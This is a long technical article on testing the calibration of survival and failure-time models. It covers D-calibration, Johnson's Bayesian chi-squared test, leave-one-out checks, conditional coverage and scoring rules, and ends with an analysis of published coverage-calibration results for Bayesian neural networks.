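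In simulations with 10,000 data sets per setting, the combined test with short periods rejected a correct model as rarely as 0.01% of the time. With ten equal periods, it did so between 0.6% and 4.8% of the time, and came closest to 5% in the larger samples. This test therefore also rejects correct models less often than the intended 5%, particularly when there are few deaths. Lee leaves a comparison with Akritas's test, the main rival, to future work, so it is not yet known which has more power. Lee's examples give every patient the same survival curve. A model with individual curves would need either the more general distribution that Lee outlines or a conversion to survival values first.

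### Removals that depend on the risk of failure

All these methods assume that a unit's removal gives no information about when it would have failed, beyond what the model already includes. Simonsen and Waagepetersen prove that this assumption can be fairly weak. Suppose heavily loaded bearings fail sooner and are also replaced sooner, so that failure and removal times are related across the fleet. If the model includes load, and the two times are unrelated among bearings with the same load, the survival values at failure and at removal are still independent, because a correct model makes u uniform at every load, so u does not depend on load.

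The assumption fails when a mechanic acts on a warning sign that the model doesn't include. Suppose vibration checks catch half of all bearings just before they would have broken. D-calibration treats each of these as if it would last as long as the model predicts for a working bearing of its age, and spreads it over later cells. Even if the model is right, the earliest cell receives about 5% of the bearings and the latest about 22%, instead of 10% each. In A-calibration, every cell has half as many failures as expected. With 200 bearings, both tests would almost certainly reject the correct model.

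The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose sensors fail at a constant rate and technicians remove half of them just before failure. The records then look exactly like those of sensors with half the failure rate and removals unrelated to their condition. A model that assumes unrelated removals would predict twice the true average life. It would still pass both tests on new data from the same workshop, and no test could detect the error from these records alone.

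Correcting this requires information from outside the test. A team that records why each unit was removed can count removals prompted by symptoms as failures, and predict the time until the unit "breaks or needs replacement". Only removals made on a fixed schedule, or for reasons unrelated to the unit's condition, are then treated as censored.

### More than one way to fail

A sensor might stop working because its battery dies or because its seal leaks. Statisticians call these competing risks because whichever happens first prevents the other. Leaks can be treated as removals when checking battery predictions only if the two causes are unrelated, and the check then applies to how long batteries would last if seals never leaked.

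A model for competing risks instead predicts, for each cause k, the probability F_k(t) that the unit will have failed from that cause by time t. In *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks*, Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues (2026) explain that D-calibration does not carry over to these models because it relies on a predicted probability that eventually reaches 1. If a sensor has a 40% chance of failing because of its battery, F_battery never rises above 0.4, so its values at the observed battery failures cannot be uniform between 0 and 1. On a breast cancer data set, D-calibration accepted the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which extends the Kaplan–Meier curve to several causes, for deaths from breast cancer but rejected it for deaths from other causes. The test should have accepted it for both, because the estimator gives correct population-wide probabilities in large samples.

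Their replacement divides F_k(T) by its final value, F_k(∞). If the model is right, this ratio is uniform between 0 and 1 among units that fail from cause k. A censored unit might still fail from any cause, so Alberge and colleagues split it among all of them. Suppose the sensor's eventual chances are 40% for the battery and 60% for the seal, and a technician removes it when each cause has reached a probability of 0.1. Its survival probability is then 0.8, so it counts as (0.4 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.375 of a battery failure and (0.6 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.625 of a seal failure, each spread over the remaining range for that cause. The calculation assumes that every unit eventually fails from one of the listed causes. As in D-calibration, the missing outcomes come from the model, so heavy censoring should bias this measure towards agreement as well.

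## Can the data that fitted the model also test it?

The checks so far all compare a fitted model with failures that were not used to fit it. A factory with only 20 failures has hardly enough data to do that. If it fits the model to ten and keeps ten for testing, an exact binomial test rejects 90% coverage only when at least four of the ten fall outside their intervals. Intervals with a true coverage of 79% would produce that result about 13% of the time. The factory would also be testing a model built on half its data, which is not the model it plans to use. It may therefore want to use all 20 failures for both fitting and testing.

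### Why fitted data look too good

Suppose the 20 sensors came from ten suppliers, two from each. The model assumes that log failure times are normally distributed around each supplier's average, with a known standard deviation σ and a flat prior on each average.

1. The average of two sensors has a variance of σ²/2. A new sensor from the same supplier therefore has a predictive variance of 1.5σ², and its 90% interval extends 2.01σ either way.
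2. The two fitted sensors lie on either side of their own average, which each of them has pulled towards itself. Their distance from it has a variance of only σ²/2, or a standard deviation of 0.71σ.
3. So if the model is right, about 99.6% of the fitted sensors fall inside their 90% intervals, against 90% of new ones.

If the true spread is 1.3 times the assumed σ, the intervals contain the failure times of only 79% of new sensors. They still contain those of 97% of the sensors used to fit the model, so the factory would conclude that its intervals were too wide when they are actually too narrow.

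The distortion is this large because the model estimates ten averages from 20 failures. The Rayleigh curve for the 23 ball bearings has a single parameter, so fitting and testing it on the same data overstates its fit far less.

### Which chi-squared distribution applies?

Pearson's statistic has K − 1 degrees of freedom for K cells when the model is fixed in advance. Estimating parameters from the same data shrinks the gaps between observed and expected counts, so the statistic tends to be smaller. In the classical result described in *A Bayesian χ² Test for Goodness-of-Fit* (Johnson, 2004), the statistic has K − s − 1 degrees of freedom if the analyst estimates the model's s parameters from the cell counts alone.

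Analysts usually fit the individual failure times instead. Chernoff and Lehmann showed in 1954 that the statistic then generally does not have a chi-squared distribution. In large samples, it behaves like a chi-squared variable with K − s − 1 degrees of freedom plus a weighted sum of the squares of s standard normal variables, with weights between 0 and 1. Its distribution therefore lies between the chi-squared distributions with K − s − 1 and K − 1 degrees of freedom.

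Each weight is the share of information about a parameter that is lost by sorting the failure times into cells. For an exponential model and ten equal cells, the weight is 0.11, so the statistic averages 8.1 instead of 9. An analyst who used 9 degrees of freedom would reject a correct model about 3% of the time instead of 5%, which is tolerable. With six parameters, the limits are 3 and 9 degrees of freedom, so a statistic of 12 has a p-value between 0.007 and 0.21. With nine or more parameters, the lower limit gives no usable reference distribution. Johnson concludes that the test is usually not useful for models with many parameters, which would include any neural network.

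### Posterior predictive p-values

Bayesians have a popular way of reusing data that needs no chi-squared distribution.

1. Draw a parameter value from the posterior.
2. Simulate as many failure times as the real data contain, using that value.
3. Calculate a chosen statistic for the simulated set.
4. Repeat many times. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one.

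Because the posterior is fitted to the data, data sets simulated from it resemble the observed data, and p-values move towards one half. An extreme example is the sensors that failed 10 times in 1,000 hours, with the 1/λ prior and total running time as the statistic. Given the data, λ times the observed total follows a gamma distribution with shape 10, and λ times the simulated total independently follows the same distribution. The simulated total therefore exceeds the observed one exactly half the time, and the p-value would still be 0.5 if the sensors had run for a million hours.

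Fitting the model accounts for only part of the variation in most statistics. For example, if sensors have a mean life of 100 hours, about 5% of them should outlast 300 hours. In large samples, estimating the failure rate accounts for 47% of the variance in the number that do. A correct model then gets a p-value below 0.05 only about 0.3% of the time, so the check is far too lenient.

A statistic that can't be matched by adjusting the fitted parameters avoids this problem. The standard deviation of exponential failure times equals their mean whatever the rate, but for the 23 bearings the standard deviation is only about half the mean. Fewer than 1% of data sets simulated from an exponential model would have a ratio this small, so this statistic shows that the exponential model is wrong.

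Johnson objects that posterior predictive p-values are not uniform for a correct model even in very large samples, which makes them hard to interpret. Gelman (2010) accepts that they are not uniform in general but rejects the label "uncalibrated". Gelman prefers them mainly because the analyst will go on using the posterior, so the check should test the posterior. That is a fair defence of using them to explore where a model fails, but it is less help to a factory that wants a known false-alarm rate.

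### Johnson's test

Johnson's solution is to evaluate Pearson's statistic at a random draw from the posterior instead of at the best estimate.

1. Draw one parameter value from the posterior.
2. Calculate every unit's survival value on the curve that this value gives, not on the averaged predictive curve.
3. Sort the survival values into K cells chosen in advance and count them.
4. Calculate X² and compare it with the chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, whatever the number of parameters.

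Johnson suggests about n^0.4 equally probable cells, which gives four for the 23 bearings, each with an expected count of 5.75. Suppose an analyst fits the exponential model with the 1/λ prior and draws a rate from the posterior that corresponds to a mean life of 85 million revolutions. The cell boundaries are 24.5, 58.9 and 117.8 million revolutions, where the survival probability is 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The cells contain 1, 10, 9 and 3 lives, so X² is 10.2. With 3 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.017.

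The exponential model also shows why the random draw works. Let T be the total life of all n bearings and λ₀ the true rate.

1. The products λ₀tᵢ determine the survival values on the true curve. Each can be written as λ₀T × (tᵢ/T).
2. For exponential lives, λ₀T follows a gamma distribution with shape n and is independent of the shares tᵢ/T.
3. Under the 1/λ prior, a posterior draw λ̃ has the property that λ̃T also follows a gamma distribution with shape n, independently of the shares.
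4. So the products λ̃tᵢ have exactly the same joint distribution as the λ₀tᵢ. The survival values at the draw are independent and uniform, as they would be if the analyst knew the true rate.

The posterior draw supplies the random variation that the chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom allows for. Using the best estimate n/T instead would remove that variation, because the product would equal n every time.

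For other models, a more general argument assumes that the true parameter comes from the prior and the data come from the model. Given the data, the true value and a posterior draw then have the same distribution, so any quantity calculated from the data and the true value has the same distribution when the draw replaces the true value. *Bayesian model assessment using pivotal quantities* (Johnson, 2007) uses this to build a class of checks. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (Covington and Miller, 2025) extends the idea by testing whether a posterior draw could plausibly have come from the prior, which can reveal faults in the prior as well as in the model of the data.

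If the true parameter is a fixed value, the result holds in large samples, provided that the data determine the parameters more and more precisely as the sample grows. Johnson proves this also for units with different predicted curves, such as bearings under different loads. The draws must come from the posterior itself. If they come from a variational approximation that is much too narrow, they all lie close to one estimate, and the statistic is again too small.

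### One draw or many?

The test's weakness is that its result depends on a random number. The exponential model's p-value for the bearings can range from 0.0002 to 0.08, depending on the draw. About 90% of draws give a p-value below 0.05, so two analysts with the same data and model would disagree about rejecting it roughly 17% of the time.

With many draws, the result no longer depends on which single draw was taken, but the statistics all use the same 23 lives, so they aren't separate tests. Johnson suggests reporting the share of draws whose statistic exceeds the 5% cutoff. For a correct model, this share averages 5% over repeated data sets. Another summary, A, is the probability that the statistic from a random draw exceeds a random chi-squared value with K − 1 degrees of freedom. It averages 0.5 for a correct model, and larger values suggest a poor fit. The results for the bearings follow.

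| Model | Median X² | Draws above the 5% cutoff of 7.81 | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10.2 | about 90% | 0.98 |
| Rayleigh | 2.6 | under 1% | 0.50 |

An upper limit on the p-value is also available without further simulation. If the model is correct, the statistic is 10.2 or more with probability 1.7%, averaged over data sets and draws. The share of data sets in which at least half the draws reach 10.2 is therefore at most 3.4%, so the exponential model's p-value is at most 0.034. *BCS TTE User's Guide* (Cook, 2006) describes software that runs Johnson's test on failure times with 1,000 draws and reports a similar bound, based on an inequality by Tomasz Rychlik.

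To get an exact p-value for A, the analyst has to simulate data sets from the posterior, refit the model to each, and see how often A is at least as large as it was for the real data. Johnson considers this unnecessary when A is below 0.5 or within a few hundredths of it.

Johnson's simulations tested a normal model on samples of 50 from Student t distributions, which have heavier tails. The statistic A, which averages over posterior draws, had substantially more power than the classical test with K − s − 1 degrees of freedom. A single draw gave about as much power as A.

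Another of Johnson's examples has more parameters than a classical chi-squared test could handle. The data are lip cancer counts in 56 Scottish districts, and one of the models gives every district its own rate. With five cells, the test statistic exceeded the 5% cutoff in about 20% of draws. The cause was a prior that pulled every rate towards zero, and with a different prior the share fell to 4.7%.

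### Censored units

Reusing the data is harder when some units have not failed. Habib and Thomas (1986), in *Chi-Square Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Randomly Censored Data*, showed that the Chernoff–Lehmann result extends to this case, and modified Pearson's statistic so that it has a chi-squared distribution in large samples. Cao, Moosman and Johnson (2010) published a version of the Bayesian test for such data in *A Bayesian Chi-Squared Goodness-of-Fit Test for Censored Data Models*.

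A simple way to include censored units is to fill in their missing survival values at random. If the survival curve from the posterior draw has fallen to v when observation of a unit ends, the analyst picks that unit's value uniformly between 0 and v. Chandra, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Common Atoms Regression for Generating Synthetic Controls in Clinical Trials*, prove that the completed set of values is still independent and uniform if the model is right and censoring is unrelated to failure. An R function called *Bayesian Chi-squared test* fills in the values the same way and returns the percentage of draws above the cutoff.

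Random filling keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, which D-calibration's even spreading does not, but it can't add evidence. If 200 sensors fail and another 200 leave on the first day, the coverage statistic with random filling averages about 19.4, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.02. The observed failures alone give a p-value of 0.0005. A-calibration avoids this dilution because it fills in nothing.

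Chandra and colleagues used the method on survival times of patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer. They considered formal tests such as Johnson's computationally infeasible for models as complex as theirs, and instead plotted the survival values from posterior draws against those expected from a uniform distribution. In a simulated example with 1,000 observations, the plot bent further from the diagonal as the model's error increased. Such plots need no reference distribution, but the analyst has to judge by eye how much bending is acceptable.

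### Leaving out one failure at a time

In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single unit, so the analyst fits the model to 19 of the 20 sensors, predicts the remaining one, and repeats this for every sensor. The table compares the options for the sensors from ten suppliers. The posterior-draw row uses the 90% intervals of the curves from a single draw.

| Check | Coverage if the model is right | Coverage if the true spread is 1.3 times the assumed |
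|---|---|---|
| Fitted sensors, predictive intervals | 99.6% | 97% |
| Fitted sensors, one posterior draw | 90% | 84% |
| Leave-one-out | 90% | 79% |
| New sensors | 90% | 79% |

Leave-one-out recovers the coverage for new sensors, but the posterior draw shows only part of the shortfall because it adds random variation to the real deviations, and that variation has the spread the model assumes.

The 20 leave-one-out results are not independent. Each sensor's prediction comes entirely from its partner, so the two errors in a pair are equal and opposite, and both sensors fall inside their intervals or both fall outside. The factory therefore has only ten distinct outcomes, and counting each one twice doubles Pearson's statistic for the coverage cells, as it did for the paired sensors on pumps. Most models have milder dependence, but any two of the 20 fits share 18 failures, so an ordinary binomial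 or chi-squared test is never strictly valid. One remedy is to simulate whole data sets from the fitted model and repeat the leave-one-out procedure on each, which takes 20 fits per data set.

The intervals here are also 15% wider than those the factory will use, because each average uses one sensor instead of two. For a model with one or two parameters, the difference between 19 and 20 failures would hardly matter.

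Twenty refits take little computation for an exponential model but a lot for a large neural network. Instead of refitting, the analyst can reuse one set of draws from the full posterior, because the posterior without unit i is proportional to the full posterior divided by p(tᵢ | θ), the probability density of that unit's failure time. The analyst weights each draw by 1/p(tᵢ | θ). For a censored unit, the divisor is its survival probability at the time observation ended. This method fails when a single unit strongly influences the fit, because a few draws then carry nearly all the weight. With two sensors per supplier, the weights have infinite variance, so the factory would have to refit.

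The factory should leave out the kind of data it wants to predict. Leaving out one sensor tests predictions for suppliers already in the data, but testing predictions for a new supplier requires leaving out both of a supplier's sensors. *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (Bayarri and Castellanos, 2007) covers grouped models like this one. A *Comment* (2007) on that paper endorses both cross-validation and simulating entirely new groups, and recommends treating them as forms of posterior predictive checking.

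With 20 failures, the factory can run Johnson's test with one fit and three cells, and a rejection would show that the model's form or prior does not suit these sensors. Leave-one-out takes up to 20 fits and estimates the coverage of future intervals, but it does not give a simple p-value. Neither method makes up for the small sample. Even with 20 new failures, an exact binomial test would detect the drop from 90% to 79% coverage only about 22% of the time.

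## Which errors does a coverage test miss?

A coverage test can pass a badly wrong model even when the test set is large and every unit has failed. Suppose a factory predicts that its sensors fail at a constant rate and last 100 hours on average, but they actually average 50. The factory's central intervals still contain exactly the right share of failures.

| Nominal coverage | Interval (hours) | Fail before it | Fail inside it | Fail after it |
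|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29 to 139 | 43.75% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 80% | 11 to 230 | 19% | 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 5 to 300 | 9.75% | 90% | 0.25% |

### Errors on opposite sides of the interval

The sensors fail at twice the predicted rate, so if the predicted probability of outlasting a given time is v, the true probability is v². The survival value u, which is the predicted probability of outlasting the observed failure time, is therefore at most v with probability v², so it has density 2u instead of being uniform. Equal-tailed credible intervals still have perfect coverage, because u falls between a and 1 − a with probability (1 − a)² − a² = 1 − 2a, which is the nominal level.

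1. The central interval of level p contains the failure when u lies between (1 − p)/2 and (1 + p)/2.
2. The probability of this is ((1 + p)/2)² − ((1 − p)/2)².
3. A difference of squares is the sum times the difference, here 1 × p, so the probability is p.

The argument holds for any model whose predicted failure rate is half the true rate at every age, not only for an exponential one. The surplus of early failures exactly offsets the shortage of late ones, so equal-tailed intervals still have the right coverage. Yet u, the predicted probability of surviving past the observed failure age, exceeds 0.5 with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, so three quarters of the sensors fail before their predicted median.

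D-calibration detects the error because it keeps early and late failures in separate cells. Its ten cells, ordered from the smallest u to the largest, receive 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 19% of the failures. With 200 failures, the average counts run from 2 to 38, where the model predicts 20 in each cell. Those counts give X² = 66 and a p-value of about one in 10 billion. The ten coverage cells would each contain 20 failures on average, as predicted.

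A team that wants to keep using intervals can separately count the failures that fall before, inside and after each one, then run a chi-squared test on the three counts with 2 degrees of freedom. The 50% interval is the most useful here. With it, about 35 failures would give an 80% chance of detecting the sensors' error, while the 90% interval would require more than 100 because few failures fall outside it.

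### Errors in different groups

Errors can also cancel between groups of machines. Suppose a fleet has 100 machines whose 90% intervals always contain the failure and 100 whose intervals contain it 80% of the time. On average, 180 of the 200 failures fall inside, which matches the predicted 90%. Testing each group separately would reveal both errors. If the true coverage were 90%, a group of 100 would have 20 or more misses only about 0.2% of the time, and no misses about 0.003% of the time.

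The survival values can also be uniform across a fleet even when the predictions are wrong for every machine. Suppose half of a workshop's bearings run under heavy load and half under light load, with survival curves exp(−(t/50)²) and exp(−(t/150)²), where t is in millions of revolutions. The workshop ignores load and gives every bearing the average of the two curves.

| | Heavy load | Light load | All bearings |
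|---|---|---|---|
| Fail inside the 90% interval (15 to 228) | 91% | 89% | 90% |
| Fail inside the 50% interval (38 to 125) | 56% | 44% | 50% |
| Fail before the predicted median (66) | 82% | 18% | 50% |

Coverage and D-calibration are both perfect for the fleet as a whole. *X-CAL* points out that the true population-wide curve meets the D-calibration condition exactly, just as the true individual curves do, which is also why the Kaplan–Meier curve passes so easily. A team that split the bearings by load but checked only the 90% intervals would still miss the error, since coverage of 91% and 89% in the groups looks fine. Running D-calibration within each group would expose it.

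### Calibration on average and calibration given the features

Marginal calibration means that 90% intervals contain 90% of failures across the whole population. Conditional calibration is much stronger, because it requires 90% coverage for every combination of load, speed, temperature and the model's other features.

No finite test set can fully verify calibration given the features. The basic reason, given by Qi, Yu and Greiner (2024) in *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction*, is that each unit supplies only one outcome.

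Suppose no two bearings in the test share exactly the same load, speed and temperature. In an "even" fleet, every bearing has a 90% chance of failing inside its 90% interval. In a "patchy" fleet, each exact combination of features is independently assigned in advance to one of two types: with probability 90%, bearings with that combination always fail inside their intervals, and otherwise they never do. Coverage given the features is therefore correct in the even fleet, but either 0% or 100% for every combination in the patchy one. Because each test bearing has its own combination, both fleets produce independent results with a 90% chance of success, so no test can tell them apart.

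Methods that construct intervals have a related limit. Conformal prediction uses held-out outcomes to adjust a model's intervals so that they have the right average coverage, whatever the true distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no method can make the same guarantee for coverage conditional on continuous features, unless its intervals have infinite expected length. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the intervals as hypothesis tests.

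Real fleets are unlikely to be patchy in this way. If bearings with similar loads have similar coverage, an analyst can learn about one from the others, but that similarity is an assumption. The usual compromise is to check coverage within groups. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that coverage given the features is correct exactly when the deviations from 90% average out to zero under every weighting of the units by their features. A group check tries only a few of these weightings, giving a weight of 1 to units in the group and 0 to all others.

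### How researchers check groups

The simplest method is to list the groups in advance. Suttaket and Kok (2025), in *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization*, trained a neural network to be calibrated in many overlapping subgroups at once. They chose some subgroups by traits such as age, sex and race, and used a program to select others from combinations of features. Including the whole population, there were 12, 25 and 24 groups in three medical data sets.

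Suttaket and Kok tested their method on records of diabetic patients who might develop eye complications. Its best-calibrated version had an average calibration error of 0.057 for the whole population, compared with 0.233 for the best competing method. But that version had a concordance of 0.624, lower than the 0.715 for the same kind of network trained without calibration constraints. They report that their method also improved calibration in the subgroups.

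Small groups limit this approach. In the data on Wilms' tumour, a childhood kidney cancer, 86% of patients were censored. An automatically chosen subgroup could have as few as 100 training patients, which corresponds to about 33 test patients and perhaps five observed relapses.

Errors within a subgroup can also cancel out in their measure, because it compares the subgroup's average predicted curve with its Kaplan–Meier curve. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (Qi, Yu and Greiner, 2024) describes the population-wide version of this comparison, called KM-calibration. If half the bearings were heavily loaded and half lightly loaded, a model that swapped the two groups' curves would still pass, because the average would be unchanged.

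An analyst who doesn't know which groups to check can search for the worst-calibrated one. In their work on conditional calibration, Qi, Yu and Greiner search "slabs", which are sets of patients for whom some weighted sum of the features lies between two limits. They use a quarter of the test set to find the worst-calibrated slab that holds at least a minimum share of the patients, then score that slab on the other three quarters.

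Finding poorly covered groups and measuring their coverage require separate data. Suppose an analyst divides 1,000 failures into 20 groups of 50 and reports the lowest observed coverage. Even if true coverage is 90% in every group, the lowest will be 82% or less about 70% of the time. Averaging the groups' absolute gaps from 90% doesn't remove the problem, since chance alone would produce an average gap of 3.3 percentage points.

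Qi and colleagues used the slab score to test a correction that shifts each patient's predicted curve so that survival values in held-out data become uniform. The correction improved the score in 64 of 69 comparisons with uncorrected models, 29 of them significantly. They could use only the 10 larger of their 15 data sets because, in those with fewer than 1,000 patients, a slab containing at least a third of the search patients sometimes contained none of the scoring patients.

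Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, replace the list of groups with a prediction problem:

1. Record for each test unit whether the outcome fell inside its 90% interval.
2. Train a classifier to predict this from the unit's features.
3. Compare the classifier's error, on units it was not trained on, with the error from predicting 90% for every unit.
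4. If the classifier does reliably better, coverage depends on the features.

In the fleet where one group has 100% coverage and the other has 80%, predicting 90% for every machine gives an average squared error of 0.09. A classifier that learns each group's true coverage gets 0.08. The difference of 0.01 is the average squared coverage gap, because each group's coverage is 10 percentage points away from 90%.

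The method can reveal errors in groups that nobody thought to list. But it underestimates the gap on average, because a real classifier never learns the coverages perfectly. A result near zero may therefore mean that the classifier is weak. The method also requires knowing whether each outcome fell inside its interval, which is often unknown for censored units.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives distribution-free limits on how much coverage can vary with the features, though it describes these limits as possibly loose.

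### Intervals too wide to be useful

Coverage also doesn't measure how useful an interval is. A program could get exactly 90% coverage without using any information about the machines, by giving nine in ten of them an interval from zero to infinity and the rest an empty one.

The workshop's population-wide curve is a milder case. If the workshop used the correct curve for each load, its 90% intervals would run from 11 to 87 million revolutions for heavily loaded bearings and from 34 to 260 million for lightly loaded ones. The population-wide interval has the same overall coverage, but it is 212 million revolutions wide, compared with an average of 150 million for the load-specific intervals, and it would be a poor guide to when to replace a heavily loaded bearing.

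Width alone isn't a good measure either, because a model can always make its intervals narrower by being overconfident. A proper scoring rule takes both calibration and informativeness into account. It gives each prediction a score based on what happened, in such a way that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between a predicted survival probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the unit survives past a chosen time and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the average score is

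p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Lower scores are better, and the minimum is at q = p. At 66 million revolutions, the population-wide curve predicts a survival probability of 0.5 for every bearing and gets an average score of 0.25. The correct curves predict 0.18 for heavy load and 0.82 for light load and get an average score of 0.145. Both sets of predictions are calibrated on average, but the correct curves have a much better Brier score. Averaging the Brier score over many time points gives the integrated Brier score, which evaluates the whole curve. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, uses the predicted probability density at the actual failure time.

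A goodness-of-fit p-value is not a proper score because it can't rank the true curves above the population-wide one. It can even score the population-wide curve slightly better. If the test sample always contains equal numbers of heavily and lightly loaded bearings, the D-calibration statistic averages 9 for the true curves but a lower 8.5 for the population-wide curve, because fixing the group sizes makes the cell counts vary less than the chi-squared distribution assumes.

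Researchers define "proper" differently. Lillelund and colleagues require that only the true probabilities get the best score, so they classify D-calibration as not proper. They count the integrated Brier score as proper when censoring is random. Alberge and colleagues call their competing-risks version of D-calibration proper because the true model gets the best possible value. They also prove that, in large samples, any estimator that is correct for the population as a whole gets that value too, so the two groups don't disagree about the mathematics.

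Haider and colleagues note that the Brier score, a scoring rule, measures calibration and discrimination together, so a poor score doesn't show which of the two is poor. It is most useful for comparing models on the same test set, with the population-wide curve as a baseline.

### Plots and tests without cells

A coverage plot shows observed coverage against nominal coverage, and a calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. Points below it mean the intervals are too narrow. The plot shows the size and direction of an error, which a p-value does not.

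The plot needs uncertainty bands to show how much deviation chance could produce. With 200 failures, a 95% band extends about 7 percentage points either way at the 50% level and 4 points at the 90% level. Each band applies to only one level, and a correct model will fall outside at least one of nine such bands roughly a quarter of the time. Judging the whole plot should therefore involve simulating a wider band.

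A coverage plot for the sensors that fail at twice the predicted rate would lie exactly on the diagonal. Plotting the cumulative share of the survival values u would reveal the error, because only 25% of these values are below 0.5 instead of the expected 50%.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test computes a p-value from the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the diagonal in such a plot. In large samples, the 5% cutoff for this gap is about 1.36/√n, or 0.096 for 200 failures. The test does not group the data into cells, so the choice of cells cannot affect the result. But the cutoff is valid only if the analyst fixed the model before seeing the test data, and the standard version of the test cannot handle censored units. The test is also weak at detecting some errors, as the table shows.

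| p-value from 200 failures | Intervals too narrow | Failure rate predicted at half its true value | One curve for both loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared test, coverage cells | 0.0005 | 1 | 1 |
| D-calibration | 0.015 | below 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the values of \|2u − 1\| | 0.004 | 1 | 1 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the values of u | 0.37 | below 10⁻⁹ | 1 |

The first column of p-values uses the factory's earlier 200 sensors, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gaps read at the cell boundaries. The other two columns assume that every count equals its average. The test on u does badly on the narrow intervals because the surpluses of early and late failures produce two moderate gaps instead of one large one. None of the four tests detects that the workshop ignored load.

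Tests at one fixed time, such as the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, suit decisions that depend on that time. Because they group patients by predicted risk, they can also detect errors that cancel across the population. In Haider and colleagues' experiments, a regularised Cox model for brain tumour patients passed D-calibration but failed the fixed-time test at all five times tested. Conversely, a Weibull regression for glioblastoma patients failed D-calibration but passed the fixed-time test at two of the five times.

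However, the result depends on the time chosen. At the 90th percentile of survival times, three of the five models that Haider and colleagues tested failed on every data set. Testing at several times also raises the chance of a false alarm. Grouping by predicted risk is impossible when every unit has the same prediction, so the workshop would have to group its bearings by load instead.

### What to report beside the p-value

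- The number of observed failures and the number of censored units.
- Observed coverage at several levels, with confidence intervals.
- The shares of failures before and after each interval.
- The same figures for groups chosen in advance, with the number of failures in each.
- The typical width of the intervals, and the width of those from a single population-wide curve.
- A proper score for the model and for the population-wide curve on the same test set.
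- The exact test, including its cells and degrees of freedom.

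## What have published coverage checks found?

Qi and colleagues proposed coverage calibration in 2023, together with two Bayesian neural networks for predicting patient survival. In 2024 another team reran those networks on four medical data sets alongside some new networks, and a later study applied the test to ball bearings. Both later studies counted a p-value above 0.05 as a pass.

### Six Bayesian networks on four medical data sets

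*Efficient Training of Probabilistic Neural Networks for Survival Analysis* tested six Bayesian networks. Two were Qi and colleagues' designs, one built on Cox regression (BNN-Cox) and one that predicts survival in separate time bins (BNN-MTLR). The other four were a network trained by variational inference and three that used Monte Carlo dropout, at rates of 10%, 20% and 50%. It used 70% of each data set for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

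METABRIC and SEER cover breast cancer patients, SUPPORT covers seriously ill adults in hospital, and MIMIC-IV covers intensive-care patients. The table is sorted by censoring and gives the lowest and highest p-values among the six networks.

| Data set | Patients | Censored | Coverage calibration, p-values | D-calibration, p-values | Networks that failed D-calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | 8,873 | 32% | 0.938 to 0.979 | 0.000 to 0.096 | 5 of 6 |
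| METABRIC | 1,904 | 42% | 0.763 to 0.865 | 0.059 to 0.760 | 0 of 6 |
| MIMIC-IV | 38,520 | 67% | 0.583 to 0.600 | 0.000 to 0.060 | 5 of 6 |
| SEER | 4,024 | 85% | 0.486 to 0.489 | 0.016 to 1.000 | 1 of 6 |

All 24 coverage tests passed, but 11 of the 24 D-calibration tests on the same networks failed. On the SUPPORT dataset, the variational network and all three dropout networks had D-calibration p-values below 0.0005 (reported as 0.000). A non-Bayesian network of the same kind passed, with a p-value of 0.229.

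Both results could be correct, because early and late errors can cancel in central intervals but not in the D-calibration cells. The failures also don't show how large the errors were. With about 7,700 test patients in MIMIC-IV, typical gaps of half a percentage point per cell are enough to give a p-value of 0.014, the value for the 10% dropout network. The integrated calibration index measures the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities of the event. On SUPPORT it was between 0.04 and 0.08 for the six Bayesian networks and 0.069 for the ordinary network that passed, so it did not separate the Bayesian networks from the ordinary one.

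The researchers suggest two reasons for the D-calibration failures. More flexible models can be worse calibrated, and the researchers had trained and tuned their networks for ranking patients rather than for calibration.

### Why did such different networks get the same p-value?

The six coverage p-values on SEER differ by only 0.003. If the test had 8 degrees of freedom, all six statistics were between 7.45 and 7.48. If it used counts, moving a single patient into or out of one interval would usually change the statistic by more than this 0.03 difference. If it used fractions, shifting coverage at all nine levels by about a tenth of a percentage point, or one patient in 805, would change the statistic by about 0.03.

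The networks themselves were not nearly that similar, as the results for Qi and colleagues' two designs on SEER show.

| On SEER | BNN-Cox | BNN-MTLR |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted survival time | 95.2 | 48.2 |
| Integrated calibration index | 0.009 | 0.056 |
| D-calibration p-value | 1.000 | 0.016 |
| Coverage calibration p-value | 0.489 | 0.486 |

(The average error counts a censored patient only if the predicted time was earlier than the last follow-up.)

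Networks this different are unlikely to have had intervals with the same coverage. A likelier explanation, inferred from the published numbers, is that the calculated coverage depended mostly on the data set and hardly at all on the intervals. The p-values also fall steadily as the share of censored patients rises, which supports this explanation. This is only weak evidence on its own, because four data sets would fall in that order by chance once in 24 times.

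A rule that counts a censored patient as covered whenever the interval ends after the last follow-up could explain the pattern. On SEER, where 85% of patients are censored, most of them would then count as covered whatever the network predicted, so observed coverage would be far too high at the lower levels. A chi-squared test on counts would reject calibration, but a test on fractions would not. With fractions and 8 degrees of freedom, coverage of about 77% at every level from 10% to 90% gives a p-value of 0.49.

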